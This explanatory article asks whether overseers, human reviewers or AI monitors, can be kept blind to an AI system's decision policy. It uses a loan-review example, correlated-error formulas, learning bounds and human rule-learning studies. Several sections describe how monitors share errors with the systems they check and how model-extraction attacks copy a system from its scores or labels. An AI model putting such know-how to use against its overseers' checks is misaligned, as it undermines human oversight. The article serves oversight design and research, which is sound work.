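# Can overseers be kept blind to an AI's decision policy when they repeatedly see its outputs?

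## What it means to keep an overseer blind, and what it is for

Blinding means withholding information from someone making a judgment so that the information cannot sway the judgment. Drug trials use it to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug, and orchestras use it when they hold auditions behind a screen. In AI oversight, blinding means keeping the people or AI models that check a system from seeing some part of how it works or what it has decided, so that they form their own view of each case. But checking a system usually involves looking at its outputs, and every output gives some evidence of how the system decides. After seeing a few hundred of them, an overseer may have learned a good deal about how the system decides, even if nobody meant to reveal it.

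### The terms, with one example

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to sort loan applications. The system takes in each applicant's income, the loan size, how many years the applicant has held an account and a few other facts, and returns "approve" or "decline". A reviewer at the bank checks these decisions and can let one stand, overturn it, or report a problem to someone senior.

The reviewer is the *overseer*, a person or AI model that checks another AI system's outputs and can approve, reject or report them. An AI overseer is called a *monitor*. The *decision policy* is the rule the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Someone may have written the rule ("decline if repayments would exceed a third of monthly income, unless the applicant has banked here for five years"), or the system may have learned it from past loans, in which case perhaps no one at the bank can state it. An *output*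 is the decision on one case, here just the word "decline". *Stated reasoning* is the explanation the system gives for its decision, such as "repayments too high relative to income". The explanation may not reflect how the system reached the decision; for example, a system that has learned to mark down certain postal codes can still cite income.

### What the bank can hide

The bank can hide the AI's policy, its stated reasoning, or its output on the application the reviewer is assessing. Hiding one of these does not hide the others.

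Suppose the bank hides only the rule. The reviewer still sees "approve" or "decline" beside each application, and after enough of them will notice that people with heavy repayments get declined and that old customers seem to be exempt. Hiding the reasoning as well would at most slow this down, because the reviewer can infer the pattern from the applications and outputs alone. The reviewer would also still see each decision while judging the application.

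Now suppose the bank withholds the system's output until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and then shows it. That output can't influence the decision, but the reviewer learns more about the policy after every application. Once the reviewer can predict the system's outputs, withholding the next one does little to keep the reviewer blind. Publishing the lending rule has the same effect sooner, since anyone with the rule and the application can work out the output. The effect of showing the system's stated reasoning is harder to predict. If the reasoning is accurate, it quickly reveals the policy, but if it is not, the reviewer may become confident about a rule that the system does not follow.

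Blinding has two levels. Under *case-level blinding*, the overseer judges a case before seeing the system's output on it, if they see it at all. Under *policy-level blinding*, the overseer does not know, and cannot predict, how the system decides. The bank's software can enforce case-level blinding by hiding one field on a screen. No screen setting can guarantee policy-level blinding, because it depends on what the overseer has already worked out.

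### Why the second judgment has to be independent

A second judgment catches the system's errors only to the extent that its own errors differ from them. If the reviewer is wrong on exactly the applications the system gets wrong, the bank pays for a review that catches none of the errors.

If a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a year, a reviewer who misses 6% of them lets 60 through, and one who misses 35% lets 350 through. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured both rates among people sorting simulated medical samples. The rate was 6% for people who worked alone and 35% for people who saw a faulty AI's suggestions.

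The rate that matters here is the reviewer's miss rate *on the system's errors*, and this can be much worse than the reviewer's error rate overall. Write *p* for the share of all cases the system gets wrong, *q* for the share the reviewer gets wrong, and ρ for the correlation between the two sets of errors. The share of cases that both get wrong is then

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of 10,000 applications and the reviewer on 6%. The formula gives 60 applications that both get wrong if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), as before, and about 238 if ρ = 0.25. The reviewer is still right 94% of the time, so a bank that tracked only the reviewer's accuracy would not notice the increase.

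A correlation of 0.25 is plausible, at least for AI overseers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that figure for the answers of language models judging the same fixed claims. In that analysis, false agreement, where both models accept a false claim, depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap. When the researchers replaced the models' answers with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. The entire reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

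Blinding can reduce only the overlap in errors that exposure creates. Two judges who have never seen each other's work can still make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same material or because the same misleading payslip fools both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. A bank could isolate its monitor completely and still have it fail on the same applications as the system. The calculation therefore supports blinding as one protection among several, and probably a weaker one when the overseer and system are already alike.

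### The general case for blinding

Robert MacCoun of Stanford Law School gave a general account of blinding in a 2020 book chapter and summarized it for the Brunswik Society in *Blinding Data in Science and Society* (2021). His account uses the lens model, a way of picturing judgment that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. For a loan application, the facts about the applicant would go in a column down the middle of a page. Lines on the right connect each fact to whether the applicant repays or defaults, and a thicker line means a stronger connection. Lines on the left connect the same facts to the reviewer's judgment, and their thickness shows how much weight the reviewer gives each one. MacCoun calls the left side the reviewer's "implicit judgment policy". Comparing the two sides shows where the reviewer relies on a fact that predicts nothing or neglects one that predicts well.

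On this account, blinding makes sense when the judge gives a fact too much weight or relies on one that is only spuriously linked to the outcome. It may be unnecessary when the judge already ignores the spurious fact or gives a relevant one the right weight.

An AI system's output fits this scheme awkwardly. The reviewer can treat it as one more fact about the applicant, and usually a very informative one: if the system is right nine times in ten, "decline" is strong evidence against the loan. A reviewer who cared only about being right as often as possible might do well to use it. It is hidden because the reviewer's job is to check it. Relying on it does no harm in the nine cases where the system is right, but makes the reviewer less likely to catch the error in the tenth.

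The first open question MacCoun lists is "Does blinding actually blind?" A judge may be able to deduce the hidden fact from the others, as a reviewer who has learned the lending rule can work out the hidden output from income and repayments. MacCoun also worries that blinding can backfire. Many jurisdictions barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, and there is evidence that employers then used race or ethnicity as a stand-in, hiring fewer people from groups they associated with crime. A reviewer denied the system's output might similarly guess it from a crude idea of what the system tends to reject, then rely on the guess. This is conjecture for AI outputs, but it is a reason not to assume that a hidden output has no influence.

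Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, extend the argument from fairness to accuracy, which is closer to the bank's problem. They cite an experiment by Koehler and Beauregard in which people who saw an adviser's numerical estimate before making their own tended to incorporate it into theirs. These people did not seem to correct for the influence, and they became more confident in the adviser than people who had made their own estimate first. Hertwig and colleagues call this an illusion of confirmation. At the bank, a reviewer who saw "decline" and agreed would trust the system more, even though seeing its decision had partly caused the agreement. To avoid this, they suggest that patients seeking a second opinion not mention the first doctor's diagnosis, and that software for the double reading of X-rays hide the first reader's finding from the second.

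Hertwig and colleagues also make clear that removed information can leak back in. Postal codes can reveal race after a designer has removed it from the data. One widely used health-care algorithm had no access to race but still gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients in comparable condition, because it used past spending to measure health and the health-care system had spent less on Black patients. They conclude that nobody should assume a blinded algorithm is unbiased without testing it where it will operate. The same standard seems right for a blinded reviewer.

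Blinding is still uncommon. One reported explanation is the assumption that people can ignore information that might bias them. A bank relies on that assumption when it shows reviewers the AI's output and asks them to make up their own minds.

### Anchoring on one output, learning from many

There are two different ways for an overseer's judgment to stop being independent, and they call for different precautions.

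*Anchoring* is the influence of a previously seen value or answer on a later judgment. A single output is enough to cause it, even in a reviewer who knows nothing about the policy and has never seen the system's work before. Case-level blinding prevents anchoring by withholding the system's answer until the reviewer has made a judgment.

A reviewer has to see many outputs to learn the policy, but can learn it even when judging every case before seeing the output. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that a nurse practitioner in Toronto came to predict a model's outputs during a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but its outputs do not inform care. A reviewer can also know a policy without adopting it. One who has worked out that the system marks down certain postal codes, and thinks this wrong, is well placed to catch the resulting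 errors, while one who has drifted into marking down the same postal codes will catch hardly any of them. *Bias inheritance* occurs when the reviewer keeps repeating the system's systematic errors after the bank has switched the system off.

The precautions can work against each other. Showing the reviewer the AI's output after each judgment prevents anchoring on that case, but it teaches the reviewer the AI's policy about as efficiently as any method could. Never showing the output prevents both anchoring and learning the policy, but the reviewer then gets no feedback, and someone else has to compare the reviewer's decisions with the AI's and act on the disagreements.

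### Can someone oversee a system they do not understand?

The main objection to keeping overseers blind is that a reviewer who does not know how the system decides may not know where to look for its mistakes, or when to trust a disagreement. Some faults also can't be seen in a single case. If the system declines slightly more women than it should, each refusal can look defensible by itself, and only someone who sees the rule or the whole run of outputs can report the fault.

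Research on real lending gives the objection some weight. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of people who take part in automated consumer credit decisions, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should be held liable for a decision they have no means to influence. They repeat legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's criticism that organizations often install a human to absorb blame, with too little training and too little explanation of their role. A blinded reviewer could easily become a rubber stamp of this kind. Blinding does prevent one kind of rubber-stamping, since reviewers cannot simply approve an answer they haven't seen, but it doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the training to judge a loan.

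Knowing the policy does not guarantee good oversight either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that disregarded gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that strongly favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed the discriminatory AI's advice as often as the fair AI's.

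That result only partly answers the objection. Everyone who got advice also got the explanation, so the experiment cannot show how reviewers would have done without the explanation. Participants' earnings also depended on how their chosen applicants performed, which gave them a reason to follow any AI they believed was accurate. The experiment does show that experienced people can follow a discriminatory policy even after it has been explained to them.

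Some knowledge about a system can help an overseer without revealing how the system decides. In a later set of experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, but nothing about the rule the AI followed. In one experiment, warned participants erred on about 17% of the cases the AI systematically got wrong, compared with roughly 30% for unwarned participants. In a further experiment, warned participants with AI support still made more errors than people who worked alone, so the warning did not make their judgments fully independent of the AI. A bank could likewise tell its reviewer what a good loan is, how often the system errs and what powers the reviewer has, while withholding the system's policy.

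The bank needs someone who is not blinded to find faults that show only in the pattern across decisions. *Why Blinding?* (2016), a chapter on the theory of blinding in medicine and the courts, describes blinding as typically a way to divide functions, so that different people hold different parts of the information while the whole system still does its job. One reviewer could judge applications without seeing the system's outputs, while a separate auditor who knows the policy examines all the decisions together. The reviewer would then often be unable to explain why the system went wrong, and the auditor's judgment of a single application would no longer count as independent.

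## Estimating how many outputs reveal a hidden rule

A reviewer who repeatedly sees the lending system's outputs will learn something about its rule. How quickly the reviewer learns depends mostly on how many rules they consider possible and how much each output reveals. We can calculate limits on a perfect learner's speed, and psychology experiments show how far people fall short of a perfect learner.

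### The smallest number that could be enough

Suppose the reviewer knows that the system follows one of *N* rules and considers them equally likely. Each yes-or-no output eliminates the rules that would have given the other answer. A lucky output might eliminate nearly all the candidates, but the most an output can reliably do is halve the list, which provides one bit of information. Reliably identifying the rule therefore takes at least log₂ *N* outputs, the number of halvings needed to reduce *N* to 1.

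Suppose each application lists 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has missed a payment. If the rule depends on a single fact, there are 40 candidates, because for each fact the system could approve either the applicants for whom it is true or those for whom it is false. There are 760 rules that join two facts with "and" ("approve if the applicant owns a home and has not missed a payment"), because there are 190 pairs of facts and each pair allows four combinations. Log₂ 40 is about 5.3 and log₂ 760 is about 9.6, so a reviewer needs at least 6 outputs to identify a one-fact rule and at least 10 to identify a two-fact "and" rule.

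These minimums assume that every application splits the remaining candidate rules evenly. Real loan applications arrive in whatever order people submit them, and many reveal nothing about the rule. If every remaining candidate rule would approve an applicant, seeing the system approve that applicant eliminates none of them.

### How many random cases are always enough

For cases that arrive at random, Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove a limit from the other side. A learner who picks any rule that fits every output so far needs no more than

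*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε

cases. Here *m* is the number of cases the learner has seen together with their outputs, *N* is the number of candidate rules, and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol ε stands for the share of future outputs that the learner can tolerate predicting wrongly, and δ for the tolerable risk that an unrepresentative run of cases leaves the learner doing worse than that. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a number of cases after which the learner has at least a 95% chance of predicting at least 90% of new outputs.

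To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it disagrees with the system on more than a fraction ε of all cases. A bad rule matches the system on one random case with probability less than 1 − ε, and on *m* independent cases with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most *N* bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all *m* outputs is at most *N*e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

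For the loan applications with 20 facts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two limits are:

| Rules the reviewer considers possible | Number of rules | Fewest outputs that could identify one | Random cases that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact decides | 40 | 6 | 67 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 760 | 10 | 97 |
| Any number of facts joined by "and" | about 3.5 billion | 32 | 250 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, a longer list of candidates does little to keep a rule hidden. Going from two-fact "and" rules to "and" rules of any length multiplies the number of candidates by more than four million, but raises the sufficient number of cases only from 97 to 250.

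The list of candidate rules still has to leave some rules out. Twenty yes-or-no facts distinguish about a million kinds of applicant, and if the system could treat each kind in any way, its outputs on some kinds would reveal nothing about the others. Reviewers learn fast because they have some idea of the form the rule takes. A bank that describes its system to reviewers as "a simple two-point checklist" has therefore told them a lot about the rule before they see any outputs.

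Many real rules use a cutoff, such as declining anyone whose repayments exceed a third of income. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, so *N* is infinite and the formula doesn't apply directly. But Schapire and Mittal point out that a cutoff can divide *m* applicants ordered along a line in only *m* + 1 ways, and this number can replace *N* in a similar bound. For a single cutoff, the number of cases needed can be calculated without that bound. A reviewer who already suspects that decisions depend only on the ratio of repayments to income needs about 37 random cases to reach the same standard of 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.

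The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the reviewer thought of the rule before or after seeing the outputs. If the reviewer wrote down one rule in advance, *N* is 1, and 30 random cases without a mismatch are enough to trust it to the same standard. A reviewer who looks through 30 outputs and then finds a rule that fits them all has much weaker evidence, because among hundreds of candidates some will fit by chance. Schapire and Mittal warn against this mistake by presenting a plausible-looking proof that removes *N* from the formula. They show that the proof fails because the learner chose the rule using the same cases that are supposed to test it.

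### Why the formula does not predict what people do

The formula gives numbers of outputs that are sufficient for an ideal learner, who will often need far fewer. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) discuss the complaint that bounds of this general kind are too pessimistic in practice. They attribute the pessimism to the fact that the bounds must hold even for the hardest rule on the list, the least helpful mix of cases, and a learner who always picks the worst rule that still fits.

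Far fewer than 97 cases can be enough. Suppose the true rule joins two facts with "and", and each of the 20 facts holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others. Every wrong "and" rule on the list then disagrees with the true one on at least a quarter of applications. Adding up the chances that each of the 759 wrong rules fits every output shows that 26 random cases eliminate all of them with a probability of more than 95%. That is about a quarter of the 97 cases, even though identifying the exact rule is a stricter standard than the earlier one of 90% accuracy.

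A learner can also predict well before identifying the rule. Suppose a learner always predicts the output that most of the remaining candidate rules give. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a learner who starts with 760 can be wrong at most nine times, whatever order the cases come in. Haussler and colleagues analyze a version that gives more weight to rules that seemed more likely at the start. This version makes the fewest errors on average if those initial weights are right. Its predictions may not match any single rule on the list, so even a perfect learner could predict the system's outputs without being able to name the rule behind them.

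People may need more or fewer outputs than this learner. They forget cases, test only one or two ideas at a time and may never think of the right rule. But loan reviewers know something about lending, so they will test a rule about heavy repayments long before one about applying on a Tuesday. A reviewer with a good hunch might learn the rule from a dozen outputs, while another could still miss it after a thousand.

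### What slows the leak

An output the reviewer expected reveals little. Suppose the bank has a second AI system that flags suspected fraud on 1% of applications. Its outputs contain an average of −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits, of information each, so identifying one of 760 rules takes at least about 118 outputs instead of 10.

When flags are rare, ε = 0.1 is also far too lax. A reviewer who always predicts "no flag" will be right 99% of the time without knowing what triggers a flag. A more sensible standard would allow errors on at most 0.5% of applications. The formula then gives about 1,900 cases, of which about 19 will carry a flag.

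This protection disappears if the bank sends reviewers only the flagged applications, which it may well do because those are the ones that need a decision. Under an "and" rule, both of the facts that trigger a flag are true of every flagged application. If each of the other 18 facts is true of half the flagged applicants, then after ten flagged cases there is about a 96% chance that only the two relevant facts are the same in all ten. The reviewer can then find the rule by looking for what the ten have in common.

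Noise slows the leak too. A system may not give the same output every time, or a colleague may have overridden some outputs before the reviewer sees them. If chance reverses one output in ten, each carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum for the 760 rules rises from 10 to about 18. The effect on the sufficient number is much larger, because the learner can no longer discard a rule after one mismatch and has to compare how often each rule fits. To be 95% sure that the mismatch rate observed for every candidate is within ε of its true rate, it is enough to have

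*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²)

cases. For 760 rules and ε = 0.1 this is 517 cases, compared with 97 without noise. Since the formula now divides by ε squared, halving the tolerance quadruples the number.

Finally, the reviewer may not have considered the true rule. Suppose the reviewer considers only one-fact rules, but the system approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions. If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, the best one-fact rule correctly predicts 75% of the system's outputs. Seeing more cases won't raise that figure unless the reviewer considers a different kind of rule. The blinding has still weakened, because without any rule the reviewer would guess only half of the outputs correctly.

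### What speeds the leak

Many systems return a score as well as a label, and scores reveal much more. If the lending system displays a whole-number score with 100 equally common values, one output can carry up to 6.6 bits.

Research on the theft of commercial AI systems shows how much difference this makes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied model extraction, in which an outsider copies a prediction system by submitting cases and recording the outputs. One common target was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

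*f*(**x**) = 1/(1 + e^(−(**w**·**x** + β))).

Here **x** is the list of *d* features, **w** the list of weights and β the constant. Anyone who sees the probability *f* can reverse the last step, since ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = **w**·**x** + β. Each case then gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitably different cases are enough to solve for all of them. If the lending system with 20 facts worked this way, 21 such scored applications would reveal all its weights and the constant.

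Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 cases on average, and never more than 113, to copy two-class models of this kind so well that the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When they hid the scores and used only the labels, the method that worked best with many cases needed about 2,050 on average, or 50 times as many, though a different method reached more than 99% agreement with 827. Hiding scores is therefore worth doing, but the models could still be copied from labels alone.

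The attack on scores doesn't require specially chosen cases, so a reviewer who sees ordinary applications with precise scores has nearly the same information as the attacker. Few reviewers would solve 21 equations in their heads, but one with a log of past outputs and a spreadsheet could recover the weights fairly well, though less exactly if the scores were rounded to the nearest percent.

Choosing the cases helps a learner who sees only labels. A reviewer who can edit and resubmit applications can start with an approved one and change its 20 facts one at a time. Under a two-fact "and" rule, the output will change only for the two facts that matter, so 20 trials reveal the whole rule. To find a cutoff, the reviewer can try a value halfway between an approved one and a declined one, then repeat this with the narrower range. Ten outputs locate the cutoff to within a thousandth of the original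 range. Label-only attacks on two-class linear models used the same idea, and Tramèr and colleagues found that searching for cases near the boundary between labels worked clearly better than submitting random ones.

They also extracted a decision tree that they had trained on German credit data, which is close to the bank's situation. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each case to an end point, which has a label and a confidence score. Only two of this tree's 26 end points shared the same label and score, so the output identified the other 24 exactly. The researchers changed one feature at a time, noted when the output changed, and recovered every path through the tree in 1,722 queries. They needed only 1,150 when they made use of incomplete applications, which the service accepted.

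More complicated models took more queries to copy. For small neural networks that returned only labels, about 108,000 queries per model produced copies that agreed with the originals on 99.2% of realistic cases, and choosing the queries strategically hardly helped. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), most research since then has aimed to copy neural networks more accurately and with fewer queries. The paper also describes a 2024 method that builds an approximate copy from a system's explanations of its decision boundaries, which suggests that showing explanations along with outputs can reveal the rule even faster.

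All of these attackers used software to try to copy the model. Their results show how much of a rule the outputs contain, which is an upper limit on what an unaided person could learn from them.

### How people learn rules from labeled cases

The best-known measurements of how people learn hidden rules come from an experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. They used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as shape, color and size, and assigned four objects to each of two categories. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its category and then learned the right answer. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* (Houser, 2024) explains that there are 70 ways to divide the eight objects in half, but only six are structurally different, since a rule about color has the same form as a rule about size.

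The original study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student worked on two of the six problems, and finished a problem after four consecutive error-free rounds of eight objects or stopped after 400 trials. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis ran the task online in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (2013), in an experiment that covered four of the six problems. The trial counts in the table come from the students, and the last column gives the share of online participants who mastered each problem within ten blocks of 16 trials.

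| Type | Rule | Average trials to finish (students) | Share who mastered it (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature decides: squares in A, triangles in B | 44 | 100% |
| II | Two features decide together: black squares and white triangles in A, the rest in B | 85 | 73% |
| III | One feature decides, with exceptions that depend on the other two | 122 | not tested |
| IV | An object belongs in A if it has at least two of three features | 127 | 56% |
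| V | One feature decides, except that one object from each category changes places | 134 | not tested |
| VI | Changing any one feature always changes the category | more than 190 | 45% |

The trial counts include the final run of at least 32 correct answers. Excluding that run, students took roughly 12 trials to learn Type I, a little over 50 for Type II and about 160 for Type VI. A learner with a perfect memory would need at most eight trials for any type, because the first eight trials showed every object once with its correct category. The students came close to this only on Type I, where a single feature determined the category. After 16 trials they had seen every answer twice, but in the next 16 they were still wrong 2.5% of the time on Type I, 16% on Type II and 34% on Type VI.

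The number of candidate rules can't explain this order. Only two of the 70 possible groupings are Type VI, while six are Type I, and a learner who considered all 70 equally likely would find every type equally hard after seeing all eight answers. People slow down when they have to attend to more features at once or can only find a longer description of the rule. Nosofsky and colleagues note that stating a Type VI rule in terms of the separate features amounts to listing the objects in each category.

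None of the six types is an "and" rule, because an "and" of two features would put only two of the eight objects in one category. Choi, in *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, tested people on such rules after telling them which features mattered. "And" was the easiest rule to learn, and the biconditional was the hardest. The biconditional puts an object in the category if it has both features or neither, and it has the same structure as Type II. The sufficient number in the formula is the same for any two rules on the same list, so a bank can't judge how quickly reviewers will learn a rule just by counting candidate rules.

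In their first attempt to replicate the study online, Crump and colleagues found that participants took nearly twice as many blocks as the students on almost every problem, largely because many never mastered it in the 15 blocks allowed. The exception was again Type I, which people learned within two or three blocks. Participants who could earn up to $4.50 learned no faster than those who received $0.75, though fewer of them dropped out.

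Better instructions seemed to help. Some participants had thought the rule changed between blocks. Crump and colleagues then made people answer questions about the task before starting, such as whether the rule would change, and returned to the simple geometric shapes used in earlier studies. Learning of Types I and IV now came close to the laboratory results, although Types II and VI remained harder online. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a system follows one stable rule may similarly give up on a pattern too early. The bank would make the rule easier to learn by mentioning that the system hasn't changed since spring.

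The advantage of Type II over Types III to V is less well supported than the rest of the ordering. In a laboratory study by Stephan Lewandowsky, 113 participants learned Types II and IV at about the same rate, and Crump and colleagues cite researchers who argue that Type II is easier mainly when the instructions encourage people to look for a rule they can put into words. In all of these studies, Type I was easy to learn and Type VI was hard. The ease of Type I matters most for blinding, because almost anyone will work out the rule when a system's outputs depend mainly on one visible fact.

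### Learning without feedback, and without being able to state the rule

In these experiments people guessed first and then found out whether they were right, whereas a reviewer who sees "decline" printed next to an application gets the label without guessing. In 2002 Gregory Ashby, Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil compared these two ways of learning. When people could put the rule into words, they learned about equally well either way. When the right answer depended on combining two measurements in a way that is hard to describe, people who guessed and received feedback did substantially better. So showing reviewers outputs without asking them to predict first probably does little to hide a simple rule, though it may help to hide a complicated one.

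People can also learn a rule without labels and without knowing that it exists. In a 1967 experiment, Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of letters that followed hidden rules about which letters could come after which. After they had memorized the strings, he told them that there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them. They did much better than chance but could say little about what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning.

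Psychologists still disagree about how much of such learning is unconscious. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau argued in 1990 that people in these experiments mostly remember which pairs of letters occurred, and can report some of this if asked in the right way. On this view, they know fragments that work for most strings but haven't learned the full set of rules. Under either explanation, a bank's reviewer may honestly say "I have no idea how it decides" and still predict most of the AI's outputs, so an interview alone can't establish that the reviewer is blind to the policy.

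Learning also continues after errors stop. McColeman, Barnes and colleagues (2014), in *Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization*, tracked people's eyes as they learned to sort pictures of invented microorganisms. In one experiment, participants knew that only two of the three features determined the category, but not which two. People gradually learned to look at the features more efficiently, and earlier eye-tracking studies that the researchers cite found that gaze kept changing well after the last mistake. If the same happens at the bank, a reviewer who can already predict the system's outputs may keep adjusting which parts of an application to read.

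### How closely the laboratory matches an overseer's job

The experiments resemble a reviewer's position in two important ways. Unless the bank never shows the outputs, the reviewer sees a label for each case, as the participants did. A loan application may have dozens of fields, but the system's decisions may depend mainly on a few of them, and people learn that kind of rule fastest. If one fact determines nearly every decision, the bank should expect reviewers to notice within a few dozen outputs.

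Other features of the laboratory make learning easier than it would be at the bank. Participants knew there was a rule and their only task was to find it, whereas a reviewer is trying to judge loans. The objects had only three features and fell into two equally common categories, and the labels were never wrong. The same eight objects also kept reappearing, so participants could master even Type VI by memorizing them. A reviewer rarely sees the same application twice and has to generalize to new ones, with 20 or more facts to choose from and perhaps days between similar cases.

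Reviewers have some advantages too. The students stopped after at most 400 trials, while a reviewer may see that many outputs in a few weeks and continue for years. Reviewers also know which facts lenders usually care about, but shape and color gave the students no such hints. Crump and colleagues asked people not to use pen and paper and excluded seven who admitted doing so. A bank's reviewers can take notes, search old files and compare impressions, and any reviewer who works out the rule can tell the others.

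These differences are too large for anyone to convert 44 trials, or 97 cases, into a number of outputs that a particular reviewer can safely see. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring a specific rule's difficulty directly, as the median number of examples people need before their error rate falls to a set level, such as 5% or 10%. Its tests used AI agents playing a hidden-rule game, so they provide no figures for humans. But a bank could try this with its own system, testing people who know lending while they judge applications. Half of them would have learned the rule by the median, so any limit on exposure would have to be based on the fastest learners.

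## How well people predict an AI system after seeing its outputs

Researchers have also tested how well people predict the outputs of AI systems, whose policies are often messier than the rules in those laboratory experiments. Most wanted to know whether explanations help people understand a system. Their comparison groups are often more useful for studying blinding, because people in those groups saw outputs without explanations, as a reviewer does when the bank withholds the system's stated reasoning.

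### How a forward simulation test works

In *forward simulation*, people study a system's outputs on some cases and then predict its outputs on new ones. Later researchers have borrowed the procedure used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020). Participants first studied 16 cases, each with the true answer and the system's output. They then predicted the system's output on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the first 16. Next, they studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new cases a second time. The first round of predictions measures how well people predict the system after seeing its outputs without explanations, and the change between rounds measures what the explanations added.

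The test cases have to differ from the explained ones, because many explanations reveal the output. If an explanation lists how strongly each fact counted for or against a loan, a reviewer can add up the figures to get the decision without learning how the system would decide on other applicants.

In a related test, *counterfactual simulation*, people see one case with the system's output and predict what the system would do if the case changed slightly. At the bank, a reviewer might see a declined application and predict whether the system would still decline it if the applicant earned 10% more.

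In either test, people can score well while knowing nothing about the system. Suppose, as before, that the bank's system is right on 90% of applications and the reviewer on 94%, and that their errors are unrelated. If the reviewer always predicts that the system will agree with their own verdict, they will be correct on 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 85%, of applications, even if they have never seen one of its outputs.

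The remedy is to choose the test cases so that the system is right on exactly half of them. If the system is right on a share *s* of the test cases and the reviewer on a share *r*, the reviewer's own verdicts match the outputs on a share

*sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

of the cases. With *s* = ½ this equals ½ whatever the value of *r*, so knowing the true answers no longer helps. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases this way. They also used equal numbers of each true answer, which meant that predicting the same output every time would score 50% too.

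In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) asked 241 people at a Spanish university to predict the outputs of a model that checked whether Amazon reviews were really about chocolate bars. After seeing 20 examples without explanations, three groups averaged between 70% and 76% on ten new reviews. The researchers balanced the reviews by type but don't describe balancing them by whether the model was right. They suggest that participants could solve the task on their own, and that some used their own criteria despite repeated reminders to imitate the model. The scores are therefore weak evidence that anyone had learned how the model worked.

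Even on a balanced test, people may match the system's errors because they independently make the same mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is right on 94% of the applications the system gets right, but on only 70% of those it gets wrong. On a balanced test, the reviewer's own verdicts would match 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62%, of the outputs. To measure what people learn from outputs, researchers also need a control group that makes predictions without seeing any, and few of these experiments included one.

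### What people learn from 16 to 50 outputs

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted the outputs of a model that labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted those of a model that used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On the forward tests, their accuracy averaged 69.7% after they saw 16 outputs without explanations. Explanations changed this average by −2.6 to +5.7 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

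One kind of explanation, LIME, did help on the income records. It estimates how much each fact pushed a particular output up or down, and it raised accuracy by about 11 points from an average of 70.7% when the researchers combined forward and counterfactual tests. The models were small by today's standards, and the confidence intervals were wide. Since everyone studied the 16 examples first, the experiment also cannot show how much of the 69.7% came from seeing the outputs and how much from shared intuitions about films and incomes.

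The examples contained more information than the students used. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning program to predict outputs on the same income task. Without explanations, its accuracy was 82.3% after 16 examples, 83.7% after 32, 85.7% after 100 and 88.7% after 1,000. Most of that accuracy came from the first 16 examples, and the next 984 added only 6.4 points. The comparison with the students' 70.7% is rough because their figure includes counterfactual tests, and Chen and colleagues warn against using the program's accuracy to forecast human accuracy. Still, a reviewer who gave a similar program a log of past outputs might be able to predict well over 70% of new outputs within an afternoon.

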